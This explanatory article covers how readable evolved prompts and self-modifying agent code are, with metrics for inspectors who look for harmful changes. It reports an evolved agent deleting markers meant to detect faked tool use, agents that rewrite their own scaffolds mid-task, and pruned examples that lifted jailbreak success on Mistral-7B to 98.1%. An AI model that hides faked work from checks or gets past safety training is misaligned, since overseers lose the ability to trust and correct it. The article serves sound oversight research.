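# How well people can understand prompts and agent code produced by evolutionary search

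## What evolutionary search changes and what an inspector has to judge

Evolutionary search improves a design by making altered copies of it, scoring them, and making further copies from those that score well. Since about 2023, researchers have applied it to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. The search produces instructions in ordinary language or program code that anyone can open, but a reader may still not know what the agent will do, why it scores well, or whether it has become harmful. This problem matters most for agents that rewrite themselves, because they can produce changes faster than people check them.

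A language model is a neural network that receives a text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation. The continuation depends on the prompt and on the model's weights, which are the numbers (often billions of them) that training has set. Developers usually put a fixed set of instructions, the system prompt, ahead of whatever a user types. A model on its own only produces text. A scaffold of prompts, tools, memory and control code, which many papers call a "harness", makes it an agent. The control code determines when to call the model, what goes into the prompt and what happens to the reply, for instance whether to run a command the model wrote.

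The searches discussed here change the scaffold and leave the model's weights fixed. An evolved variant is a prompt or agent program produced by repeated variation, scoring and selection.

### One generation of the search

Most systems run a version of the loop that *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) gives in pseudocode. The system selects some earlier agents, writes a new one, scores it, adds it to the archive, and repeats. Researchers implement these steps differently, and their choices affect what record an inspector has to work with.

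The loop begins with a parent. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, a system for evolving prompts, drew two candidates at a time from a population of 50 and bred from the one with the higher score. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, a coding agent that edits its own code, instead drew parents at random from a growing archive, in proportion to a weight:

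weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here *a* is the share of test tasks that the agent solves, and *n* is the number of its offspring that can still edit code. An agent that solves half its tasks gets a weight of 0.5 if it has no such offspring and 0.1 if it has four. An agent that solves only 20% of its tasks and has no such offspring gets about 0.05, so weak agents still reproduce occasionally. A good agent's ancestors therefore need not each have improved on their parents. In the run that Zhang and colleagues describe in most detail, the best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored lower than their parents.

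The mutation operator, the procedure that turns a parent into a changed copy, is usually a language model. In Promptbreeder, the basic operation is P′ = LLM(M + P). The system joins a "mutation-prompt" M to the parent prompt P, and the model's continuation becomes the new prompt P′. One mutation-prompt is an instruction to reword the parent prompt as if for a child. Promptbreeder also evolves the mutation-prompts in the same way. Unlike a random mutation in biology, which mostly alters a small part of the genome, a language model can replace an entire text in a single step.

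The search then measures the copy's fitness, the score it uses to decide which variants to keep. Fernando and colleagues used accuracy on 100 questions drawn at random from a training set. Zhang and colleagues gave each new agent 10 coding tasks, then 50 more if it passed that stage, and another 140 if it ranked among the best. Scores on samples of this size are noisy. A prompt whose true accuracy is 80% will typically score about 4 points above or below that on 100 questions (the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100)), so an offspring that beats its parent by 3 points may be no better.

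Last, the search keeps or discards each variant. Promptbreeder overwrites the losing candidate with a mutated copy of the winner. The Darwin Gödel Machine archives every offspring that runs and can still edit code, and discards the rest. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, 51.3% of offspring could still edit code. Neither rule favors a variant for being easy to understand.

After many generations, each surviving variant has a lineage, which consists of the variant and its chain of ancestors. A diff lists the lines added, removed or changed between a parent and its offspring.

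### Three systems and the text they produce

Promptbreeder evolves only prompts, usually in pairs. The model answers a question under the first prompt, then turns that answer into a final one under the second. For detecting hate speech, the search produced two long paragraphs of criteria and advice, while for school mathematics the best prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION". Some prompts that evolved alongside worked examples became nonsensical.

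In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) had a language model, the "meta agent", write whole agents in Python. Each agent is a single function that takes a task and returns an answer, using a fixed framework of fewer than 100 lines. The best agent for a set of visual puzzles is about 65 lines long. It gets five solutions from the model, collects criticism from a simulated human and three simulated experts, revises each surviving solution three times and bases its final answer on the best three. The code is ordinary Python with comments and short English instructions.

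The Darwin Gödel Machine edits the code repository of a coding agent, including its prompts, tools and workflow. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Later versions could view selected lines and replace particular strings. They also made several attempts at a task and used another model call to choose among them. The chain of code changes behind the best SWE-bench agent fills about fourteen pages of the paper's appendix.

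Zhang and colleagues did not let the agent change the outer search, meaning the archive and the choice of parents. Other designs have fewer limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), *Gödel Agent* and *Hyperagents* make the modification procedure editable, which gives an inspector more code to examine. Live-SWE-Agent, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), changes its own scaffold while it works on a task, so the scaffold that finishes a job may differ from the one that somebody approved. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement. A high score is therefore poor evidence of what an agent's descendants will be like.

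### What an inspector may hold

In the best case an inspector has all of the following:

- the final text of the variant
- the diffs between each parent and its offspring
- the full text of the ancestors
- the scores, preferably with the tasks behind them
- the notes that the search wrote about its own edits

How much of this exists depends on the system. For each line of descent, Promptbreeder stores only the past members that were once the best in the population. Zhang and colleagues promised to release their whole archive with diffs, prompts, settings and logs. Sakana AI took part in that work, and its plain-language account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, says this record exposed an agent that had removed the markers the researchers used to detect faked tool use.

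The notes are an unreliable guide to the code, even though reading them looks like the quickest way to understand a long lineage. In ADAS, the meta agent writes a name and a "thought" for each program, which explains the idea behind it. The agent then revises the program twice. In the second revision, it is instructed to correct the code and repeat the earlier thought, and it gets the same instruction for each of up to five repairs after a crash. The thought in the archive can therefore describe an earlier draft of the code. The generated names can also be confusing, and Hu and colleagues replaced one for that reason.

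In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one model writes the note before another makes the edit. OpenAI's o1 reads the logs of a failed task and proposes one improvement, and the coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then writes the code. The proposal records only what was requested, so an inspector has to read the diff to see what the agent did.

Comments inside the code can mislead in the same way. In the puzzle-solving agent from ADAS, one line has the comment "Avoid redundancy". The line splits all the criticism into single words, drops the repeats and joins the remaining words in arbitrary order. The next model call receives the result under the title "Structured Feedback". A reader who trusts the comment will expect tidy, shortened advice. The agent was still the best one the search found for these puzzles.

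### Four separate questions

Hu and colleagues favour searching over code partly because code is "often readable", and they expect this to help with debugging and safety. They present this as a reason for their design, not as a measured result. Zhang and colleagues, a team that includes Hu and both co-authors, warn that repeated self-modification could lead to "increasingly complex and uninterpretable internal logic". Both statements can be true, because someone can easily read every line of a program and still be unable to work out what the whole program will do.

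Legibility here covers readability, comprehension, score explanation and harm recognition. Readability is how easily a person can parse a text as language or as code, and researchers can measure it with ratings or reading times. Comprehension is how well a reader can predict what a variant will do, and researchers can test it by comparing the reader's predictions with actual runs. Score explanation is a correct account of which features of a variant cause its score. Testing it requires ablation, which means removing one part and measuring how the score or behaviour changes. Harm recognition is spotting a change that makes the agent do something its overseers would reject, and testing it requires cases where the right answer is already known.

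An invented example shows how they come apart. Suppose a shop evolves the system prompt of an agent that handles refund requests, with the share of cases closed on the same day as fitness, and the search ends with this:

> Read the customer's message twice. Reply warmly and in full sentences. Where details are missing, settle the matter in the simplest way. Leave nothing open overnight.

The prompt is easy to read, but its effect is harder to predict, since "the simplest way" might lead the model to ask for a missing receipt, pay without one or refuse. Suppose test runs show the model politely refusing every customer who has not attached a receipt. A reader asked to explain the high score might credit the careful double reading, but ablation shows that the score stays the same without the first sentence and collapses without the third. The shop's managers would reject this behaviour at once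 if they saw it, because their policy is to ask for missing receipts. But the prompt doesn't mention refusing anyone, so a manager who only read it could understandably approve it by mistake.

### How this differs from interpreting weights

Much research on understanding AI systems concerns the model's weights. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a triple (S, H, θ), where S is assets such as memory, skills and tools, H is the architecture that organises the work, and θ is the model's weights. It treats these as progressively deeper places to intervene. A lesson stored deeper can influence more decisions but is harder to attribute or reverse.

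An inspector of a scaffold can read its words and named functions, and can delete a sentence, restore an ancestor or run two versions side by side. This is an advantage over interpreting weights, which starts from unlabelled numbers and takes experiments to find out what any group of them contributes. The advantage is limited because the words take effect only through the weights of whichever model processes them. Fernando and colleagues compare a prompt to a program for the language model. On that comparison, the inspector can read the program but has no description of how the model runs it.

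Zhang and colleagues tested their best SWE-bench agent with models that had played no part in the search. The evolved code raised the share of solved tasks from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 23.0% to 33.0% with OpenAI's o3-mini. A person who had only the code could not have told how much it would help each model.

### Measuring how well an inspector detects harm

Studies of harm recognition report their results in a few standard measures. Suppose an inspector reads 1,000 diffs, of which 20 are harmful, and flags 64 of them:

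| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful diffs | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless diffs | 49 | 931 | 980 |

Recall is the share of real cases that the inspector catches, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the inspector wrongly flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 15 of 64, or about 23%. Accuracy would be a poor substitute for these measures, because an inspector who flagged nothing would still be right on 98% of the diffs.

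Precision depends heavily on how common harmful changes are. If 200 of the 1,000 diffs were harmful and the inspector's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, the inspector would raise 150 correct flags and 40 false ones, and precision would rise to 79%. An experiment in which a large share of the samples is harmful will therefore overstate the precision to expect when searching a long lineage for a few bad changes. Recall and the false-positive rate carry over better, provided that the changes in the lineage are no harder to judge than those in the experiment.

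## Why some evolved prompts stay readable and others become gibberish

Some prompt searches return readable paragraphs of instructions. Others return strings like "StaffAreaFocusHardware Advisory", a prompt for sorting news stories that *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (Wang, Hu and Bing, 2025) cites as an example of text that works on a model but makes no sense to people. Both kinds of search usually measure fitness by how often the model answers correctly, regardless of how the prompt is worded.

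Whether an evolved prompt stays readable depends mainly on the mutation operator, the method the search uses to change prompts. A language model that rewrites a prompt usually returns ordinary language because it was trained to produce it. A procedure that swaps or deletes single tokens (units of text, usually words or parts of words) has no such tendency. The starting text also matters. In one 2026 experiment, a search that included fluency in its score still produced gibberish when it started from random tokens.

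### Rewriting by a language model

Promptbreeder picks one of nine mutation operators at random, and in most of them a language model writes the new prompt. These operators differ in what the model reads first. One gives it the task description followed by "A list of 100 hints:" and takes the first hint as the new prompt. This operator ignores the parent prompt, and Fernando and colleagues included it so that a search that had drifted from the task could return to it. Another lists the best earlier prompts in the lineage and has the model continue the list. A third shows the model correct solutions and asks it to infer the instruction.

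EvoPrompt, which another group developed at the same time, also relies on a language model. As Fernando and colleagues describe it, EvoPrompt uses one fixed instruction to have the model mutate or combine prompts, and another to have it vary the difference between two parents. It starts from hand-written prompts, so its first generation is already readable. GEPA, a system from 2025, gives the model a record of what the agent did and what went wrong, and has it write a better instruction. In all three systems the model writes the new text token by token, choosing tokens that are likely to follow the preceding text, so the result is normally grammatical.

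Selection can also favour clear wording indirectly. In one run on grade-school mathematics, Fernando and colleagues recorded how often each evolved mutation-prompt produced a better task-prompt. Mutation-prompts that asked for clarity did comparatively well. "Please summarise and improve the following instruction" succeeded 24.1% of the time, and one that asked for separate sentences, "simple and easily understandable", succeeded 17.8% of the time, compared with 3.4% for "A list of 100 hints". But these rates come from a single run, and the gains could equally have come from shorter or more specific prompts as from clearer ones.

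### How rewriting can still go wrong

Promptbreeder produced some very strange prompts. In its best pair for AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction word problems, the second prompt was "You know what's cool? A million dollars." In its best pair for SVAMP, another set of word problems, the first prompt was "visualise solve number". The model solved 87.8% of the AddSub problems with the evolved pair, compared with 74.4% with a hand-written prompt that told it to make a plan and carry it out. On SVAMP, it solved 90.2% with the evolved pair and 86.3% with the hand-written prompt.

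A third example is readable but describes the wrong task. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, with questions such as where one would find a revolving door, but the best pair of prompts for it tells the model to solve a "multiple choice math word problem". The researchers supplied those words in the problem description, which is identical to the one for a real mathematics test and looks like a copying error. The search kept the false description, as it can keep any mistake that does not lower the score, and the pair scored 85.4%.

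The prompts became odder when the search evolved worked examples alongside them. The first prompt for SVAMP was "08-02-2013 - 09-02-2013", and the two prompts for AddSub were "The mutant" and "mutant". Promptbreeder scored 93.7% on SVAMP and 87.1% on AddSub. Fernando and colleagues observe that the worked examples dominate in this setting and the task-prompts matter less to fitness, so the task-prompts often drift into nonsense. Biologists call a similar process neutral drift, in which mutations that make little difference to survival accumulate by chance. The nonsense may remain because fixing it would do little to improve fitness, and it probably has no hidden meaning.

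Several of Promptbreeder's settings made such drift more likely:

- The language model had no training in following instructions, so it only continued whatever text it received. "The mutant" looks like a leftover from "INSTRUCTION MUTANT", the label that marks where the new prompt should begin.
- The system wrote new prompts at a high temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often. It began between 1.0 and 2.0 and could itself evolve, whereas the model answered questions at a temperature of 0.
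- In the mathematics runs, each new prompt could be at most 50 tokens long. This probably explains one that warns at length against believing hearsay and stops in the middle of a sentence.
- When a search got stuck, the researchers could put a string of random characters in front of the prompt before the model rewrote it.

Some of the strangeness was deliberate, because the researchers wanted variety. One of the mutation-prompts they supplied at the start was "Modify this instruction in a way that no self-respecting LLM would!"

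### Replacing tokens one at a time

Searches that change individual tokens usually use very short prompts. One well-known method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) tested on ten-token prompts in *BayesPrompt*. For each position, GCG uses the model's gradients (estimates of how a small change would affect the score) to list promising replacement tokens. It then makes a batch of copies of the prompt, each with one replacement at a random position, and keeps the copy that scores best. This is the same cycle of variation, scoring and selection as in evolution, though researchers do not usually call it that.

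Nothing in this cycle makes a new token fit its neighbours. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts, and hardly any of them are sentences. Many of the others can still push the model towards the right answer. Nando Tezoh and colleagues call the task ill-posed because the desired answer alone does not determine the prompt. A search guided only by the answer will therefore most likely end at a string that nobody would write.

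### Deleting tokens with PromptQuine

PromptQuine, the system that Wang and colleagues built, only deletes tokens. It starts from a readable prompt of *n* tokens, usually a few worked examples for the task. Each variant is a mask, a row of *n* ones and zeros, and the variant's text consists of the tokens marked 1 in their original order. Treating each word as one token, a mask might look like this:

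| Let's | work | out | step | by | step | to | be | sure | we | have | the | right | answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the faster of its two versions, the search runs as follows:

1. It fills a population with 30 copies of the original prompt, so every mask contains only ones.
2. To choose a parent, it draws a fifth of the population at random and takes the variant with the highest fitness.
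3. It copies the parent's mask and changes between one and four ones to zeros. It never changes a zero back, so a lineage cannot recover a word that it has lost.
4. It makes and scores 50 offspring in this way, and the best 30 replace the whole population, including their parents.
5. It stops when the average prompt is shorter than 15 tokens or when it has tried a set number of prompts, 10,000 by default.
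6. It takes the best few per cent of all the prompts it tried, tests them again on a larger set of 200 examples, which includes those it used for fitness, and returns the winner.

For classification tasks, the fitness on each example is

fitness = k × (P(correct label) − P(most likely wrong label))

where *k* is 200 if the model gives the correct label the highest probability and 180 if it does not. The formula has no term for grammar. Deleting "the" therefore costs nothing unless it changes the model's answers.

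The best-known example comes from a pilot study with a simpler procedure. It goes through the prompt from left to right, tries deleting each token, and accepts the deletion if the score improves or falls only slightly. Wang and colleagues applied it to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems that take several steps:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No prompt | 17.7% |
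| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% |
| The full sentence, beginning "Let's work this out in a step by step way" | 81.5% |
| "Let's work out step by step to be sure we have the right answer" | 85.3% |
| "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer" | 86.7% |

The last prompt beats the full sentence by 5.2 points, but 3.8 of those points came from deletions that left a grammatical sentence. The deletions that broke the grammar added only 1.4 points, and the published table gives no margins of error. Someone who wanted to keep the prompt readable could have stopped one step earlier with only a small loss in score.

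The final prompt is also much easier to interpret than the output of GCG, because every word comes from a readable sentence and the words are still in order. The pruned examples for classification tasks often keep the answer words, such as "great" and "terrible" for film reviews. Anyone who has the original prompt can compare the two versions to see what the search removed.

Pruning also helped on later models. Wang and colleagues ran Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, released in 2024, on six classification tests. When the original prompts contained one worked example for each possible answer, PromptQuine removed about half the tokens and raised average accuracy from 69.6% to 77.5%. With four examples for each answer, accuracy rose from 72.0% to 81.3%. The simpler left-to-right procedure raised the model's score on grade-school mathematics from 68.0% to 77.1%.

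These gains depend on details that look trivial. The researchers ran PromptQuine on three formats for the same test, which differed only in features such as spacing, separators and slight wording changes. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy after pruning ranged from 60.8% to 75.1% depending on the format.

Pruning also works for harmful goals. The researchers used two examples of a model complying with harmful requests to get new requests past the safety training of Mistral-7B-Instruct. With the original examples, 47.2% of attempts succeeded, according to a safety classifier. After a search pruned the examples, using the classifier's output as fitness, 98.1% succeeded.

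### Perplexity as a measure of fluency

If a search is to take readability into account, it needs a number that it can compute for thousands of variants. The usual choice is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a prompt *q* with tokens q₁ to qₙ:

perplexity(q) = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log P(qᵢ | q₁ … qᵢ₋₁) )

The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. To calculate perplexity, the formula averages the logarithms of these probabilities, reverses the sign and takes the exponential of the result. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, the same as for a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is low for ordinary sentences and very high for random strings.

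Perplexity is only a proxy for readability, because it measures how well a model predicts the text, not how easily a person understands it. Promptbreeder's best pair of prompts for grade-school mathematics with worked examples had "1, 2, 3, 4" as its second prompt. Any language model would find most of that sequence easy to predict, but it means nothing as an instruction. A prompt full of legal terms may have high perplexity and still be clear to a lawyer. Perplexity also depends on the model used to compute it, and it doesn't measure whether a fluent sentence describes what the agent will do.

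Nando Tezoh and colleagues measure fluency with −log P(q), the total surprise of the prompt, without dividing by the number of tokens. If every token has a probability of 1/20, a 10-token prompt scores about 30 and a 20-token prompt about 60, although both have a perplexity of 20. A search that minimises the total therefore tends to prefer short prompts, even when a longer one would be easier to follow.

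### Putting fluency into the search

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty from the fitness:

new fitness = task score − λ × log perplexity(q)

The weight λ sets how much task performance the search will give up for fluency. The search still produces gibberish if λ is too low, and it may produce bland sentences that do little to improve task performance if λ is too high.

Nando Tezoh and colleagues derive a weight from probability theory instead of choosing one. They treat the search as a problem of inference: given a desired answer *a*, which prompt *q* probably led to it? By Bayes' rule, P(q | a) is proportional to P(a | q) × P(q). The most probable prompt is then the one that minimises

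−log P(a | q) − log P(q)

The first term is small when the prompt makes the answer likely, and the second is small when the prompt is fluent. GCG in its usual form minimises only the first term, which on this account is why it produces gibberish.

Their own method, which gives the paper its name, does not simply look for the minimum. It draws samples from the probable prompts. A version of the model that they trained on reversed text reads the answer and writes a fluent first question backwards from it. The sampler then edits this question many times. An edit replaces one or two tokens 60% of the time, inserts a token 20% of the time and deletes one 20% of the time. Any new token comes from a language model's own predictions for that position. The sampler accepts the edited question q′ in place of q with probability

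min( 1, [P(a, q′) × Q(q | q′)] / [P(a, q) × Q(q′ | q)] )

P(a, q) is P(a | q) × P(q), so it reflects both how likely the answer is given the question and how fluent the question is. Q(q′ | q) is the probability of proposing the edit from q to q′, and including it corrects for the sampler proposing some edits more often than others. The rule sometimes accepts a worse question, which helps the sampler escape dead ends. In practice, the acceptance rate settled at about 2% of edits.

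The researchers tested this on 371 questions with known answers, using Llama-3.2-1B, a small model they had trained further on similar questions. GCG still produced gibberish when they added the fluency term but started from random tokens. One search for a question with the answer "Roger Federer" ended with "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel". When they gave the same search a fluent start, it became much more fluent and came close to their own method. Without the fluency term, a fluent start helped only partly, and the prompts stayed far less fluent than real questions.

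So the fluency term worked well only when the search started from readable text, probably because GCG changes one token at a time. Starting from a random string, it would need many changes to reach a sentence, and most of the strings along the way would still be gibberish. A language model avoids this problem because it can replace the whole string at once.

The sampler's questions are mostly readable, though some are clumsy or miss the point. For an answer about the two sides in the First World War, it produced "was the and fought in ww1 together too?", and the model answered "France". No people rated the questions, but a language model acting as judge picked the sampler's question as the most plausible in 329 of the 371 cases. This comparison favors the sampler because it was compared only with versions that had started from random tokens. In a second test, on grammar, the judge's instructions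 also included the names of the four methods.

Fluency can also hide a change of meaning. Nando Tezoh and colleagues report that earlier work with a fluency penalty produced fluent prompts that had little in common with the original question. *BayesPO* (2026), a separate method with a similar name, starts from prompts that a language model wrote and uses gradients to help search over their tokens. For the task of giving a word's opposite, the search changed an instruction about transforming "the word" to one about translating "a sentence" and added "However, I'm glad that there's no instruction to do that". Accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. The new prompt is about as easy to read as the old one, but it describes the task less well.

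### Whether fluency costs performance

Comparisons of readable and unreadable prompts point in both directions. The widest set comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested several methods on the same six classification tasks. RLPrompt is a search over single tokens. It trains a small network by trial and error to choose the tokens, and it typically produces gibberish. Promptbreeder's instructions are usually fluent, and here they stood next to an unpruned set of worked examples. The table gives average accuracy:

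| Model | Worked examples only | RLPrompt | Promptbreeder | PromptQuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 41.0% | 58.7% | 50.6% | 58.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 49.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemma-7B-It | 61.5% | 66.0% | 67.6% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 69.6% | 67.5% | 75.8% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 72.6% | 68.7% | 78.7% | 81.0% |

RLPrompt beat Promptbreeder by about 8 points on GPT-2, a model from 2019, but lost by 10 on the largest Llama model. Training in following instructions may explain part of the reversal, since it should help a model use a meaningful sentence. General ability probably matters too, because Promptbreeder also won by 7 and 9 points on the two Llama models without that training. On these tests, at least, requiring fluent text became less of a handicap as models improved.

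PromptQuine's results are harder to interpret. It beat Promptbreeder on every model in the table, by 1.7 points on the smaller Llama model and 2.3 on the larger one. Promptbreeder's original code was unavailable, so the researchers rebuilt it, which they acknowledge may have biased the comparison slightly. PromptQuine shortens the worked examples, while Promptbreeder leaves them unchanged and adds an instruction, so PromptQuine's advantage may come from removing distracting material and have little to do with grammar. A search that deleted only whole phrases, so that every variant remained grammatical, would help separate the two explanations.

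Results on individual tasks can differ widely from these averages. On PIQA, a test of practical common sense, RLPrompt reached 85.9% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while a readable worked example reached 75.4%. But when the task was to rewrite positive reviews as negative ones or vice versa, RLPrompt scored 8.3 on a combined quality measure, compared with 54.4 for readable examples.

Two other results suggest that making a token search produce more readable prompts does make those prompts less effective. Wang and colleagues tested PIN, a relative of RLPrompt designed to produce more interpretable prompts. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it scored 79.5% on telling opinions from facts and 77.9% on sorting news stories, while RLPrompt scored 82.9% and 84.7%. Nando Tezoh and colleagues found that their fluent questions made the desired answer slightly less likely than the original human questions did, whereas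 ordinary GCG made it much more likely. However, they scored each prompt on producing one fixed answer, and a system prompt has to work on new inputs.

*BayesPO* reports better results for fluent search. Its prompts stayed readable, and accuracy at picking out which of two sentences describes a cause rose from 88% to 92%. Fluent rewriting is also reasonably fast. On the task of telling opinions from facts, Wang and colleagues measured 18 minutes for EvoPrompt and 28 for Promptbreeder, compared with 12 hours for RLPrompt and between 4 and 18 minutes for PromptQuine. Rewriting by a language model is therefore a reasonable default for anyone who wants to be able to read the result, though it will probably score a few points lower on some tasks. The largest model in these comparisons dates from 2024, and the gap could differ on the strongest current models.

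## Whether the wording of a prompt explains its effect

What an evolved prompt says does not always explain why it scores well. Some high-scoring prompts are gibberish, and some readable ones contain sentences that have little to do with the task. Readers usually assume that a prompt works through what it says, so if it tells a model to check its arithmetic, they credit the checking for a high score, which may have another cause.

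### Measuring the distance between two prompts

Testing the assumption requires a way to compare prompts by their effects. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For an original prompt p* and a substitute p:

distance = average over outputs d of [ log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p) ]

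The outputs d are texts that the model writes in response to the original prompt, and P(d | p) is the probability that it writes d in response to p. The distance is therefore the average drop in the log-probability of these outputs when the substitute replaces the original prompt.

Suppose a model answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time under the original prompt, but 60% and 40% under the substitute. The distance is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. It would be zero only if each answer had the same probability under both prompts. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on the order of the prompts, and swapping them gives 0.31. It may also differ from one model to another.

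A model can write too many different paragraphs to list, so Melamed and colleagues estimated the average from a sample of outputs.

### Unintelligible prompts with a similar effect

They took 100 instructions from a public collection and sampled 100 outputs for each from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023. They then ran GCG, the search that replaces one token at a time, to find a prompt that made those outputs as likely as possible. For comparison, they showed GPT-4 the same outputs and had it guess the instruction. Three of the results were:

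| Original prompt | GPT-4's guess | Distance of the guess | Distance of GCG's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Describe the star formation process." | "What leads to the creation of new stars?" | 16.3 | 4.4 |
| "Name two ways to aerate soil." | "How can I aerate soil in my garden?" | 19.4 | 3.7 |
| "Create a data model for a driver on a car-sharing platform" | A question asking for an example of such a model | 15.9 | 1.6 |

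GCG's prompt for the first row was "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect". Melamed and colleagues call such a prompt an "evil twin" of the original. The distance is measured over a whole output, so a value of 4.4 means that a typical output is about 80 times less likely under the twin than under the original. Under GPT-4's fluent question, a typical output is about 12 million times less likely than under the original.

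GCG ended closer to the original prompt than GPT-4's guess in 92% of cases when it started from that guess, but in only 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens. Adding a penalty for poor fluency made the prompts more readable, but the search without the penalty came closer to the original in 70% of cases.

Similar meaning to a reader is weak evidence that two prompts will have a similar effect on a model. A person would say that GPT-4's question about stars means almost the same as the original prompt, but its effect on Vicuna was further from the original's than that of a garbled string. This doesn't show that nonsense works better than plain language, because the original prompts were readable and had a distance of zero by definition. GPT-4 also made only one guess, while GCG tried many candidates against the same measure used to compare the results.

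The twins also worked on other models. Melamed and colleagues gave the 100 twins they had found on Vicuna to a range of models and had GPT-4 rate, from 1 to 3, how well each response answered the original prompt. The share of responses with the top rating was 75% for Gemini Pro, 62% for GPT-4 and 36% for Claude 3 Haiku, compared with 71% for Vicuna-7B itself. Many twins keep recognisable words, so these models may have guessed the request. The twin of the soil prompt, for example, was "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", in which "két" is Hungarian for "two", a number missing from GPT-4's fluent guess.

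### Which tokens carry the effect

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, took such prompts apart. They chose unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, recorded how a model continued each one, and used a version of GCG to find ten tokens that produced exactly the same continuation. Their main analysis covers 208 of these prompts for Pythia-6.9B, an open model without training in following instructions. They deleted tokens one by one as long as the continuation stayed the same, then tried replacing each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. The tokens differed in what they contributed:

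- About 20% were dead weight that the researchers could delete. The search has to fill ten slots even when fewer would do, which probably explains why these tokens are there. Nearly half of them were digits, punctuation, code fragments or similar debris.
- The last token almost always mattered. It usually led naturally into the continuation, as an opening quotation mark leads into a quotation.
- Key tokens had few possible substitutes, and these tended to be related in meaning. "Iran" could stand in for "Tehran".
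- Fillers had to be present, but many unrelated tokens could take their place.

Pruning makes these prompts shorter without turning them into sentences. One prompt led the model to write that a film is a mess but worth seeing. After pruning, it consisted of "pulls", "Ryan", "critics", "embry" and an opening quotation mark. A reader can connect "critics" and the quotation mark with a film review, but would hardly have predicted the sentence. The four researchers labelled the tokens that seemed important, and their labels fitted the experiments fairly well. The typical token they labelled important had 2 substitutes, and the typical unimportant one had 15. However, they had seen the continuation before labelling the tokens, so they showed that people can partly explain such a prompt afterwards, which is easier than predicting what it will do.

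Some tokens contribute their ordinary meaning even in a garbled prompt. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one such prompt changed the continuation from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. Word order also mattered, since shuffling the tokens nearly always destroyed the effect.

Melamed and colleagues had found fewer unneeded tokens. When they replaced single tokens with a placeholder for unknown text, the outputs generally shifted more for the twins than for ordinary prompts. Both findings can be right, because KL distance registers any shift in the probabilities, whereas Rakotonirina and colleagues checked only whether the most likely continuation stayed the same. Replacing a token with a placeholder also adds something strange to the prompt, which deleting it does not.

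Natural sentences contained even more removable text. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in the original Wikipedia prompts without changing the continuation. So a reader who assumes that every word of a fluent prompt matters would be wrong about most of them, at least for this model and this kind of text.

Training a model to follow instructions may make machine-made prompts for it harder to shorten. The researchers could shorten 60% of the machine-made prompts for OLMo-7B, another open model, but only 27% of those for its instruction-trained version. They could still remove at least one token from 92% of the natural prompts for the instruction-trained version.

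### What happens inside the model

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, found that two small models from 2022, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, processed machine-made prompts very differently from human ones, which suggests that a garbled prompt is not just a badly spelled instruction. The models had to complete facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. For that task, a search produced the prompt "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough", placed after the name of the place, which beat sensible phrasings such as "belongs to the continent of". Across all the tasks, OPT-1.3b answered 46.1% of questions correctly with machine-made prompts and 28.8% with human ones. The machine-made prompts had a perplexity of about 30,000, compared with 400 for the human prompts.

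The researchers then recorded which internal units each prompt activated and measured the overlap between prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The overlap was 33 to 66 for prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 for prompts of different kinds. Units typical of human prompts responded mostly to ordinary words. In the smaller model, many units typical of machine-made prompts responded to programming terms and numbers. Kervadec and colleagues could not explain how such units helped produce the right continent.

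They also tested whether similar prompts lead to similar answers. In the larger model, the correlation between prompt similarity and answer agreement was 0.58 for pairs of human prompts, but 0.18 when a human prompt was paired with one made by token search. Experience with ordinary instructions therefore gives a reader some basis for comparing the effects of two ordinary prompts, but little for comparing an ordinary prompt with one made by token search.

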